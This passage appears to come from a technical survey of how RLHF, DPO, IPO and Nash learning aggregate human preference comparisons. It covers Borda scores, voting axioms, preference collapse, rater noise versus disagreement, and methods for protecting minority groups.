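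With uniform sampling, a response's Borda score is its average percentile, meaning the share of all responses that a rater likes less (counting ties as half), averaged over raters. A rater's favourite response gets the same percentile whether the rater needs it badly or likes it only slightly more than the rest. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises school students about university admissions. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information may decide whether they can afford college. Including it would give a higher average reward, but leaving it out gives a higher Borda score.

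Following the majority would not solve this problem, since the majority also prefers to leave the information out. But the fitted reward can differ from the average reward even when the majority preference in every pair matches the order of the averages. Suppose that in the five-rater group, the three raters who prefer A give A, B and C rewards of 10, 1 and 0, and the other two give them 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, which match the majority preferences, yet B still gets the highest fitted reward.

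No fitting method could reliably avoid such errors from the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons, however many there are, do not determine the order of the average rewards. They also show that the Borda order, which the fitted rewards follow, matches the order of the average rewards if each response's reward varies around its average independently and with the same, reasonably regular distribution. This condition is plausible for careless mistakes that affect all responses alike, but much less plausible when only some responses divide raters.

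Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the second case in a small simulation. Each option was a number *a* between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was *a*. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was either 2*a* or 0 with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The average utility was therefore equal to *a* across the whole range, but the exact Borda score fell from 0.90 to 0.45 at *a* = 0.8. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda score, as the theorem predicts.

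Shirali and colleagues show how this can favour a compromise that hardly anyone strongly wants. One type of reader gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, a second gives them 4, 1 and 0, and a third gives them 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries have the higher average reward, 1.33 compared with 1. But if each reader follows Bradley-Terry, medium summaries have the highest Borda score, with 50.3% of choices favouring them over each alternative. With τ = 0.1, uniform sampling and a uniform reference policy, maximising the average reward would produce medium summaries 2% of the time, while DPO produces them 36% of the time.

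In another of their examples, increasing one response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's order of the other two. The reversal is minor, because raters split 50.2 to 49.8 between those two responses. An example based on a Pew Research Center survey is more telling. The survey asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues treated the four answers as responses and estimated a reward for each answer within three political groups. The third answer had the highest Borda score, but the fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A moderate change in μ changed the Borda winner. The opinions are real, but nobody compared the answers in pairs, so the result depends on the assumption that a group's answers reveal how strongly it prefers each one.

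Some evidence also comes from language models. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness, without indicating which criterion applied to each. They then tested each reward model on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Training data | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
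|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of comparison preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time, apparently because that response was more helpful in the narrow sense. This is a practical drawback of reducing two criteria to one score. It is weak evidence for the Borda result in particular, because other ways of averaging the two criteria could have produced a similar compromise.

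### Which voting axioms reward fitting violates

Social choice theorists judge voting methods by axioms, which are general requirements that a good method should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward fitting. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the fitted reward scores the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between pairs of responses form a ranking, and the reward model can express that ranking, the fitted reward reproduces it.

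With the five-rater group, the Bradley-Terry fit violates the second axiom because it ranks B first, even though other rewards would match every majority. More comparisons or a larger reward model would not fix this.

Pareto optimality holds if the rewards are unrestricted, the pairs are independent draws and each rater has a consistent ranking. If every rater prefers y to y', then anyone who prefers y' to a third response also prefers y to it, so raters prefer y to any third response at least as often as they prefer y' to it. Since they also prefer y to y', y has the higher Borda score.

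This argument fails when the reward model can't give each response its own reward. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. They prove that the logistic, hinge and exponential losses, among others, can then violate both axioms, even when every rater ranks all the responses. A reward model is linear in this sense if training adjusts only its last layer.

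Their counterexample for Pareto optimality uses two features. Responses a, b and c have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of raters ranks them a, b, c, and everyone else ranks them c, b, a. The share of raters who prefer a to b equals the share who prefer b to c, so the best Bradley-Terry fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The first feature alone produces this spacing, so the second gets a weight of zero. Add a near copy of c, called c', with slightly less of the first feature and an even smaller amount more of the second. The majority prefers c' to c because it cares strongly about the second feature, and the minority prefers c' because it dislikes the first. The fitted reward still ranks c above c', because c' has less of the first feature and the second carries no weight. Near copies of a and b complete the example and barely change the fit.

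The majority's feature weights in the paper, (1, 1), would put c above c', but giving the second feature more weight fixes the example. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) finds a smaller violation with one rater and three responses when training also limits the size of the weights. It also shows that three responses whose features do not lie on a line avoid the violation without such a limit, as long as the comparisons are complete and the fit is finite. In the original example, c and c' are almost identical and have almost equal rewards, so the policy would barely favour the worse one. The violation of majority consistency in the five-rater group has a much larger effect.

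Ge and colleagues also consider a loss that penalises the reward only for disagreeing with a majority. This restores majority consistency, but they prove that with linear rewards, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their own rule satisfies both axioms. It scores each response by the number of others it beats by a majority, then fills the ranking from the top in order of score, skipping any choice that a linear reward can't express or that contradicts a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reaches similar guarantees with linear programming, a standard way to optimise under linear constraints. The second version of the method first removes enough majority preferences to break every cycle. Any solution it finds then satisfies Pareto optimality and majority consistency, and ranks a Condorcet winner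 first if there is one.

Both approaches require knowing which option in each pair the majority prefers and which preferences are unanimous. A dataset with one judgement per pair doesn't provide this information directly. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples or first fitting a complete ranking for each rater. They present their results as theory and do not claim that their rule would train a better language model.

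### The case for the Borda score

Violating majority consistency is a failure only if the majority should decide. In the five-rater group, three raters rank A first and two rank it last, while two rank B first and three rank it second. B's average rank is 1.6, and A's is 1.8. A developer whose assistant must give all five the same answer has good reason to prefer B, because it has broader support. A method that uses only the direction of each majority can't account for this, since it treats the 60% preference for A over B the same as the unanimous preference for B over C.

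Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that choosing the response with the highest Borda score satisfies both Pareto optimality and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that moving a response up in raters' rankings never makes the method less likely to choose it. Methods that look for a Nash policy, which a later section covers, satisfy only Pareto optimality. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that the cap on each rater's influence can also be desirable, because a method that followed the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

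This defence works best when μ is chosen deliberately. Broad support here means support against the responses sampled from μ, and a developer rarely has reason to care how many raters prefer B to C if no acceptable policy would answer C. With uniform sampling, C makes up a third of the responses, and that share alone decides between A and B. If a generator produces many similar poor answers, the responses that gain are those that beat the poor answers by the widest margin, even if they lose to a better rival.

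Raters can also exploit the Borda score. The three raters who rank A first could help A, without lying about it, by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. If one of them does so, A and B tie, and if two do, A comes first with 0.57 to B's 0.50. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive in general, though a paid rater who judges a few random pairs has little opportunity to act on it.

### Preference collapse

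Even a reward that fits the raters perfectly can lead to a policy that rarely or never gives the response many of them prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first of two responses, and the reference policy gives each with probability one half. The best RLHF policy gives the first response 60% of the time at τ = 1 and 98% of the time at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, that share approaches 100%, even if only 51% of raters prefer the first response. According to Liu, Long and colleagues, fully optimised RLHF with little or no KL penalty tends to converge to a single response whether or not a Condorcet winner exists.

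Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point to a second cause, the reference policy. If 60% of raters prefer a response but the reference gives it a probability of only 1%, RLHF at τ = 1 raises that probability to just 1.5%. They call it preference collapse when a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They found that the reference often gave two responses to the same prompt extremely unequal probabilities, possibly because a longer response has a much lower total probability. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the reference does not remove the problem.

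Their remedy is to match the policy to the reward model, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)). For any two responses, the policy's odds then equal the odds that Bradley-Terry predicts. To get this policy, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers and maximise

average of r(y) − log π(y), with y drawn from π.

Up to a constant, this is RLHF with τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based only on π(y) achieves the match, except those that differ by terms that don't affect the optimum.

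A uniform reference is a poor starting point for a language model, because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense. In the first experiments, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues then applied the new bonus only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold α, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. They trained Llama 2 7B this way and measured the KL divergence between the policy's odds and the reward model's odds on pairs of responses. These are the results at τ = 1.

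| Method | Divergence from reward model | Length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Matching, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Matching, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

With α = 0.3, the divergence fell by 29%, and the best result on the OPT model was a 41% reduction. But the policy was still far from matching the reward model, and its answers more than doubled in length. Entropy, which is meant to measure how varied the answers are, also fell. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method brings the policy's odds closer to the reward model's, but not the claim that users would see a wider range of answers.

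Matching the reward model also doesn't guarantee that the policy represents the raters. In the five-rater group with uniform μ, the matching policy gives A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, although 60% of the raters rank A first, 40% rank B first and nobody ranks C first. The policy can also favor an answer because it can be worded in more ways. Suppose raters are indifferent between coffee and tea, and a model can recommend coffee in three equally good ways but tea in only one. If all four responses have the same reward, the matching policy recommends coffee 75% of the time.

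A developer might instead want each response to appear as often as raters rank it first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out that pairwise preference probabilities don't contain enough information for this. If half the raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A, every pair splits evenly and half the raters rank A first. If half instead rank B over A over C and the other half rank C over A over B, every pair still splits evenly, but nobody ranks A first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the range of first-choice shares that the comparisons allow and choose a policy that guarantees each response some fraction of its share.

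## Telling rater error from rater disagreement

If 60% of judgements favour A over B, every rater may be unsure and choose A six times in ten, or 60% of raters may always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. When each anonymous rater makes only one judgement, A wins with probability 0.6 in both cases, so RLHF trains the same policy in both, and so does DPO. The same problem arises with any number of responses, because raters who all chose at random with the group's overall probabilities would produce the same records.

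The two cases call for different policies. If everyone is unsure, always answering A is slightly better for everyone, and knowing more about the user would not help. If users fall into two groups that are each sure of their preference, always answering A gives 40% of users the response they reject. The developer might then train a model for each group, ask users what they want, or vary the answers.

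### What can separate the two cases

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third case, in which raters have no preference but must pick a response. All three groups in the table choose A 60% of the time.

| Raters | Two raters disagree | One rater contradicts an earlier answer | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 0% |
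| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The rate at which different raters disagree, minus the average rate at which a rater contradicts their own earlier judgement, is twice the variance, across raters, of the probability of choosing A. Repeated judgements therefore show how much raters differ from one another, and a "no preference" option shows how many were guessing.

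The calculation assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, so a rater who remembers the first answer will look certain. Raters can also make the same mistake consistently, and Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that every lasting disagreement reflects a difference in values. The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations, they used 512 single judgements per pair and could reliably separate the three cases only after adding both repeated judgements and judgements with the extra option, up to 64 of each.

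Rankings of three or more responses can also reveal rater types. Suppose half the raters give A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the other half give them −1, 0 and 1. If each rater follows Bradley-Terry, every pair splits 50:50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses opposed types like these to prove that one comparison per rater cannot recover the types, however many raters there are. But if each rater picks the best of the three, the two groups together pick B 24% of the time, while indifferent raters pick it 33% of the time.

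An earlier theorem from econometrics shows that one such choice per rater can be enough to recover the whole distribution of rewards. This requires that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that choices have the same logistic noise as in Bradley-Terry, and that the responses shown vary enough and don't depend on the rater's type. The theorem assumes unlimited raters, so it doesn't establish how many a developer needs.

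Rater identities help because they link one person's judgements on different pairs. With enough varied comparisons, a developer can estimate the weight each rater gives each feature, but more features require more comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without any information about raters, no method that minimises an average loss can consistently estimate how much the reward difference between two responses varies from rater to rater.

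### Errors that affect every pair equally

The simplest model of error flips every label with the same probability ε. A wins a record if the rater prefers A and the label stays as it is, or if the rater prefers B and the label flips. The observed probability is therefore

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.1, a true preference probability of 0.8 becomes 0.74. *ROPO* (2024) proves that DPO's fitted probabilities shift by the same amount. As long as ε is below one half, the response preferred by the majority stays the same.

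The Borda ranking also stays the same. Averaging the formula over opponents turns each Borda score, p(y ≻ μ), into (1 − 2ε)p(y ≻ μ) + ε, so the differences between scores all shrink by the same factor. IPO divides these differences by τ, so the flips have the same effect as raising the KL weight from τ to τ/(1 − 2ε). For the five raters with τ = 0.1, flips at ε = 0.1 raise the effective weight to 0.125. With a uniform reference and uniform μ, IPO then answers A 35% of the time, B 60% and C 4%, compared with 33%, 65% and 2% without flips. With unlimited data, a developer who knew ε could undo the effect by lowering τ.

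Flipping labels with the same probability ε for every pair makes the observed preferences violate Bradley-Terry. Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.9. Bradley-Terry then gives 0.988 for A over C. At ε = 0.1, the three observed probabilities become 0.82, 0.82 and 0.890, but Bradley-Terry would predict 0.954 for the third from the first two. The responses still fit on one scale if the curve (1 − 2ε)σ(z) + ε replaces σ(z). Careless labelling alone can therefore cause a failed loop test, even if all raters share one reward function.

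### Correcting the DPO loss for a known flip rate

Write ℓ(h) = −log σ(τh) for the DPO loss on a record with log-ratio gap h. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

(1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract that term instead and rescale:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

The rDPO loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. If the true probability is 0.8 and the flip rate ε is 0.1, DPO fits the observed 0.74 and rDPO recovers 0.8. cDPO fits 0.69 because it in effect flips the labels a second time. cDPO's advantage is that it keeps the gap finite when a pair has only one record.

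On such a pair, rDPO makes overfitting worse. DPO's gradient weight on a record shrinks as the gap grows, but rDPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to it, or 0.125 at ε = 0.1. With no opposing record, the loss falls without limit as the gap widens. The theory avoids this by bounding the policy's parameters. Even with its correction for flipped labels, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels for the same guarantee, which is 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

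Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, rDPO averaged a reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. SLiC reached 0.90, ordinary DPO 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. At this flip rate, IPO's effective KL weight is five times its nominal value, so a lower τ might have recovered some of the lost reward. In RLHF, applying rDPO's correction to the reward model raised PPO's average reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

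Another approach limits the effect of any one label. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which cannot exceed 1. Its theory covers randomly flipped labels and a stronger kind of corruption, in which a share of the labels comes from an arbitrary source.

### Looking for individual wrong labels

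More recent methods try to identify wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each record a weight that represents the probability that its label is right. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1. The weight falls when the policy strongly contradicts the label, and a weight below one half reverses the direction of training for that record. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each record as a mixture of a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. The proportions depend on how the policy's gap for that record compares with its gaps for other records. Training starts with ordinary DPO because an untrained policy provides no evidence about which labels are wrong.

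A single label is limited evidence of whether the rater made an error. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and correct labels are equally common, even someone who knew the true preference probabilities would misjudge whether a label was flipped 20% of the time on pairs where p = 0.8. Finding every flip among 20,000 records would require reward differences of about 10, large enough that more than 99.99% of raters agree on every pair.

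They randomly flipped a share of the labels in a set of about 20,000 comparisons, then used the set to test several methods on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, with a reward model as judge.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
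| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The flips barely hurt the last two methods, but probably not because the methods detect them. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped records no more often than chance. Reliability weighting was better targeted, with 26% to 51% of its total correction on flipped records, yet its win rates were about the same. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were deliberately flipped. They may be correcting errors already in the dataset or simply keeping DPO from widening its gaps too far.

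These methods can also treat disagreement as error. If 40% of raters really prefer B, their labels will conflict with a policy that has learned to favour A, and the method may weaken or reverse those labels. With rDPO, the developer decides how much disagreement to treat as error by setting ε. At ε = 0.4, the correction turns an observed probability of 0.6 into (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1, which removes the minority's preference.

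### Errors that favour one kind of response

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a short answer A to a long answer B. Raters who prefer B always choose it, but those who prefer A choose B by mistake 30% of the time. A is then chosen in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the records, and B becomes the majority choice. The overall error rate is 21%, but correcting the records as if both groups erred at that rate gives A a probability of 0.48, so B still wins.

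*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) lets the flip probability vary from record to record. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts this probability from the responses' length, how predictable their text is and the policy's implicit rewards. But every feature has the same value whichever response won. FA-DPO can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes on long responses or on pairs of very different length, but not that their mistakes favour the longer response.

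Two experiments show how hard such errors are to remove. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with labels flipped to favour shorter responses. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, predicted preferences less accurately than ordinary DPO. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, flips that depended on an irrelevant feature left DPO's estimate at an angle of 0.59 to the true direction of preference. Their own method reduced this only to 0.57, while correct labels gave 0.15.

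Statistics also can't show that a preference for longer answers is an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias but concedes that people often do prefer more detailed answers, which are usually longer. Before treating this preference as a mistake, a developer needs other evidence, such as whether raters still prefer the longer answer after reading both carefully.

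### Whose preferences should count

If a disagreement is real, the developer has to decide how much weight each rater gets. Suppose 60% of raters give response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, while the other 40% give A 0 and B 4. Each rater always chooses the response they value more. Without a KL penalty, common rules for weighting the raters give very different policies.

| Rule | Share of answers that are A | Whose preferences count |
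|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100% | The larger group's |
| Maximise average reward | 0% | Everyone's, according to strength |
| Maximise the lowest group's reward | 80% | The worst-off group's, whatever its size |
| Minimise the largest regret | 20% | Those of the group that loses most relative to its own best policy |
| Match first choices | 60% | Everyone's first choice, equally |
| Train a policy for each group | 100% for one group, 0% for the other | Each user's own group's |

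Pairwise choices don't show how strong a rater's preferences are, so methods that need this information usually infer it from how consistently raters choose, using the Bradley-Terry model. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for different kinds of raters should maximise average reward, which requires more information about the raters. *The Sign Estimator* makes the related criticism that standard reward fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little when raters differ.

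### Distributions of scores

In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. Such a model can reproduce the five-rater group's preference rates exactly, which no single set of scores can do. If B always scores 2, C always scores 1, and A scores 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, then A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B always beats C.

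The developer can treat the wide range for A as a warning that A divides raters. A cautious developer could rank responses by a low percentile of their scores, which would put B first. This gives priority to the raters who like a response least, and the developer has to choose the percentile. The test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier supports using such models as a warning. But the same distribution would fit if every rater were unsure about A, so it can't show whether the cause is disagreement or error.

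### Mixtures of rater types

Chidambaram and colleagues' method, EM-DPO, looks for groups of raters. It assumes a fixed number of rater types and trains a policy for each, using a standard statistical procedure, expectation-maximisation. It first calculates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, given all of that rater's choices. It then trains every policy with DPO, weighting each rater's records by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. Suppose two types are equally common, and each of a rater's choices has probability 0.8 under the first type and 0.4 under the second. The probability that the rater belongs to the first type is 67% after one choice and 97% after five.

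The main experiment simulated 1,500 raters from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. The best EM-DPO policy for each country predicted 71.0% to 76.7% of choices correctly, compared with 68.1% to 75.4% for a single DPO policy. The average gain was only about half a percentage point, and accuracy fell slightly for Indonesia and Mexico, but EM-DPO produced larger gaps between preferred and rejected answers.

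A second experiment used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each rater made only one choice. EM-DPO's accuracy for the opposites was 52% and 55% when raters chose between two responses, and 58% for both when they chose among three, which supports the identification result. DPO given the true types and plenty of data reached 76% and 77%, so EM-DPO failed to recover most of the difference, because of either the data or the method.

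To use a mixture, the developer must train and store several policies, choose the number of types and, at least when raters compare pairs, collect many judgements from each person. The approach also assumes that users should get what people like them prefer, and the developer still has to identify each new user's type.

### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, avoids that last problem by training one policy for everyone. It sorts raters into groups, fits a reward model to each and maximises the reward of the worst-off group. *Distortion of AI Alignment* mentions it as one of several ways to combine the reward models of different clusters. The drawback is having to train several reward models and then run reinforcement learning against all of them.

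The rule treats a group of 1% the same as a group of 99%, and it depends on comparing rewards between groups. In the table, it gives the second group its preferred answer only 20% of the time because that group values B so highly that a few B answers match the first group's reward. The result also depends on where each group's rewards have their zero point. Adding 10 to both of the second group's rewards would leave every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged but make the policy always answer A. A developer must therefore set a common scale before using the rule, since comparisons alone don't provide one.

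Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses compared with its own best policy. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its regret, but rescaling them does. In the polling experiment, their combined policy had a largest regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. For the invented personalities, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14.

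### Answers in proportion to first choices

The population-proportional method of Kim, Zhang and colleagues needs neither rater identities nor strengths. If a share w of raters rank y first, at least that share must prefer y to any other response. The lowest preference probability of y against any rival, u(y), is therefore an upper limit on w. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to its limit:

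π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y'), summing over all responses y'.

In the five-rater group, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. They sum to 1, so the policy matches the first-choice shares exactly, as it does for the three-rater cycle. When the limits sum to more than 1, each response is guaranteed only its first-choice share divided by that sum. The rule also restricts manipulation, so a group that makes up 40% of raters can't raise its favourite's probability above 70% by misreporting its preferences.

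Kim, Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Every film's probability was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, while RLHF gave some people's favourites no probability. But the policy won only 60% of comparisons with randomly chosen films, while RLHF won 78%. An additional parameter shifts probability towards the responses with the highest limits. At its extreme setting, the policy always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, but no rule can always select the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group a share.

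A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same trade-off on invented questions about favourite colours. The proportional policy guaranteed each colour 9% of its first-choice share and won 62% of comparisons with the original model, while DPO guaranteed almost nothing and won 86%. On more realistic prompts about style, the guarantee rose from 38% under DPO to 50% under the proportional policy, and the win rate barely changed. Training the proportional policy takes about as much compute as RLHF and more than DPO.

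The rule counts every rater's first choice equally and ignores their lower choices. It also treats random error as minority support. If 10% of the five raters' labels flip, C's limit rises from 0 to 0.1, and the policy answers C 9% of the time even though every rater prefers B to C. Subtracting the error first would prevent this, but we can't estimate ε from anonymous single comparisons without further assumptions.

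## Training for the policy that no other policy beats

IPO scores a response by how often it beats responses sampled from a distribution μ. In Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues instead compare it with responses from an opponent policy that changes during training. They aim for a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

### The preference game

Two players each choose a policy, π and π'. Each policy produces a response, and the first player's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers the response from π:

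p(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') p(y ≻ y'), summing over all pairs.

The first player gets p(π ≻ π') and the other gets 1 − p(π ≻ π'). The first player wants the policy with the highest worst-case payoff, meaning its payoff against the opponent that does best against it. Every policy wins half the time against itself, so this worst-case payoff can't exceed 1/2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy reaches 1/2, and any policy that does is a Nash policy. If both players use a Nash policy, neither can gain by switching.

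In the five-rater group, if the opponent always answers A, a policy that answers A with probability a wins with probability 0.5a + 0.4(1 − a), which is below 0.5 unless a = 1. The Nash policy therefore always answers A, although RLHF, DPO and IPO all favour B when μ is uniform.

In the three-rater cycle, let a, b and c be the policy's probabilities of answering A, B and C. The policy avoids losing to an opponent that always answers A only if c ≥ b. The condition is a ≥ c for an opponent that always answers B, and b ≥ a for one that always answers C. All three conditions hold only when the probabilities are equal, so the Nash policy gives each response a probability of one third.

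Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the Nash policy mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that any such mixture contains at least three responses. With only two, the response that beats the other would also beat the mixture. In their ranking models, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n. This result, like their result on cycles, assumes that a rater's ranking treats even near-identical responses as unrelated.

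### Adding the KL penalty

With a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the first player's payoff becomes

p(π ≻ π') − τ × KL(π || π_ref) + τ × KL(π' || π_ref).

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash policy for any τ above zero. Against a fixed opponent, the best policy has the closed form derived earlier for ΨPO. At the equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

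π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

Two different policies can't both satisfy this condition. If π₁ and π₂ did, taking logarithms and subtracting would give

τ × [KL(π₁ || π₂) + KL(π₂ || π₁)] = p(π₁ ≻ π₁) − p(π₁ ≻ π₂) − p(π₂ ≻ π₁) + p(π₂ ≻ π₂).

The right side is 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0, and both KL divergences are zero only if the policies are identical.

For the five raters, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the solution gives A a probability of 0.643, B 0.306 and C 0.051. IPO with the same τ gives B 0.646 because it always compares responses with a uniform μ. In the game, the opponent also changes. B wins most often against C, so its win rate falls as the opponent answers C less often. A overtakes B once the opponent answers C less than 20% of the time, the same threshold as for μ.

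With a strong penalty, C never becomes that rare.

| KL weight τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.372 | 0.270 |
| 0.43 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.643 | 0.306 | 0.051 |
| 0.02 | 0.987 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Above a τ of about 0.43, the Nash policy favours B, so the Condorcet winner comes first only if the penalty is weak enough.

For the three-rater cycle with a uniform reference, the Nash policy gives each response probability 1/3 at every τ. It also doesn't depend on which responses raters saw, as long as the preference probabilities are accurate. By contrast, the RLHF policy chose B 82% of the time when C made up half the samples. With only two possible responses, A's win rate exceeds B's by p(A ≻ B) − 1/2 against any opponent, so IPO's policy is the same as the Nash policy.

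### Nash-MD step by step

One classical way to solve such games is fictitious play, which trains each new policy against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. For language models, this would mean storing every earlier model and generating text from all of them. Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD that needs only the current policy and the reference. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that penalise each step for moving too far.) Each step, with step size η, has two parts:

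1. Build an opponent m by mixing the current policy with the reference, so that m(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Update the policy so that the new π(y) is proportional to m(y) × exp(η × p(y ≻ m)).

The step size is 2/(τ(t + 2)), with t counting from zero, so the reference's weight in the mixture, ητ, starts at 1 and falls to 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. The opponent in the first step is the reference, and the step produces the IPO policy for μ = π_ref. The table shows the first steps for the five raters at τ = 0.1, with probabilities in the order A, B, C.

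| Step | Opponent | Policy after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.65, 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.38, 0.47, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.51, 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.46, 0.09 | 0.55, 0.43, 0.02 |
| Limit | 0.64, 0.31, 0.05 | 0.64, 0.31, 0.05 |

By the second step, the opponent answers C less than 20% of the time, and A starts to gain on B.

After T steps, the KL divergence from the Nash policy to the current policy is at most

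8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

The proof shows that after each step, the divergence is at most (1 − ητ) times its previous value, plus 2η². The divergence shrinks because the Nash policy gets at least half the payoff in the penalised game against any opponent, including m. The bound applies to the latest policy, whereas the usual guarantee for fictitious play applies only to an average of past policies. But the bound can be very loose. In this example, it is 200 after three steps, while the true divergence is about 0.04. The uniform starting policy has a divergence of 0.30, and the bound doesn't fall below that until roughly step 2,700.

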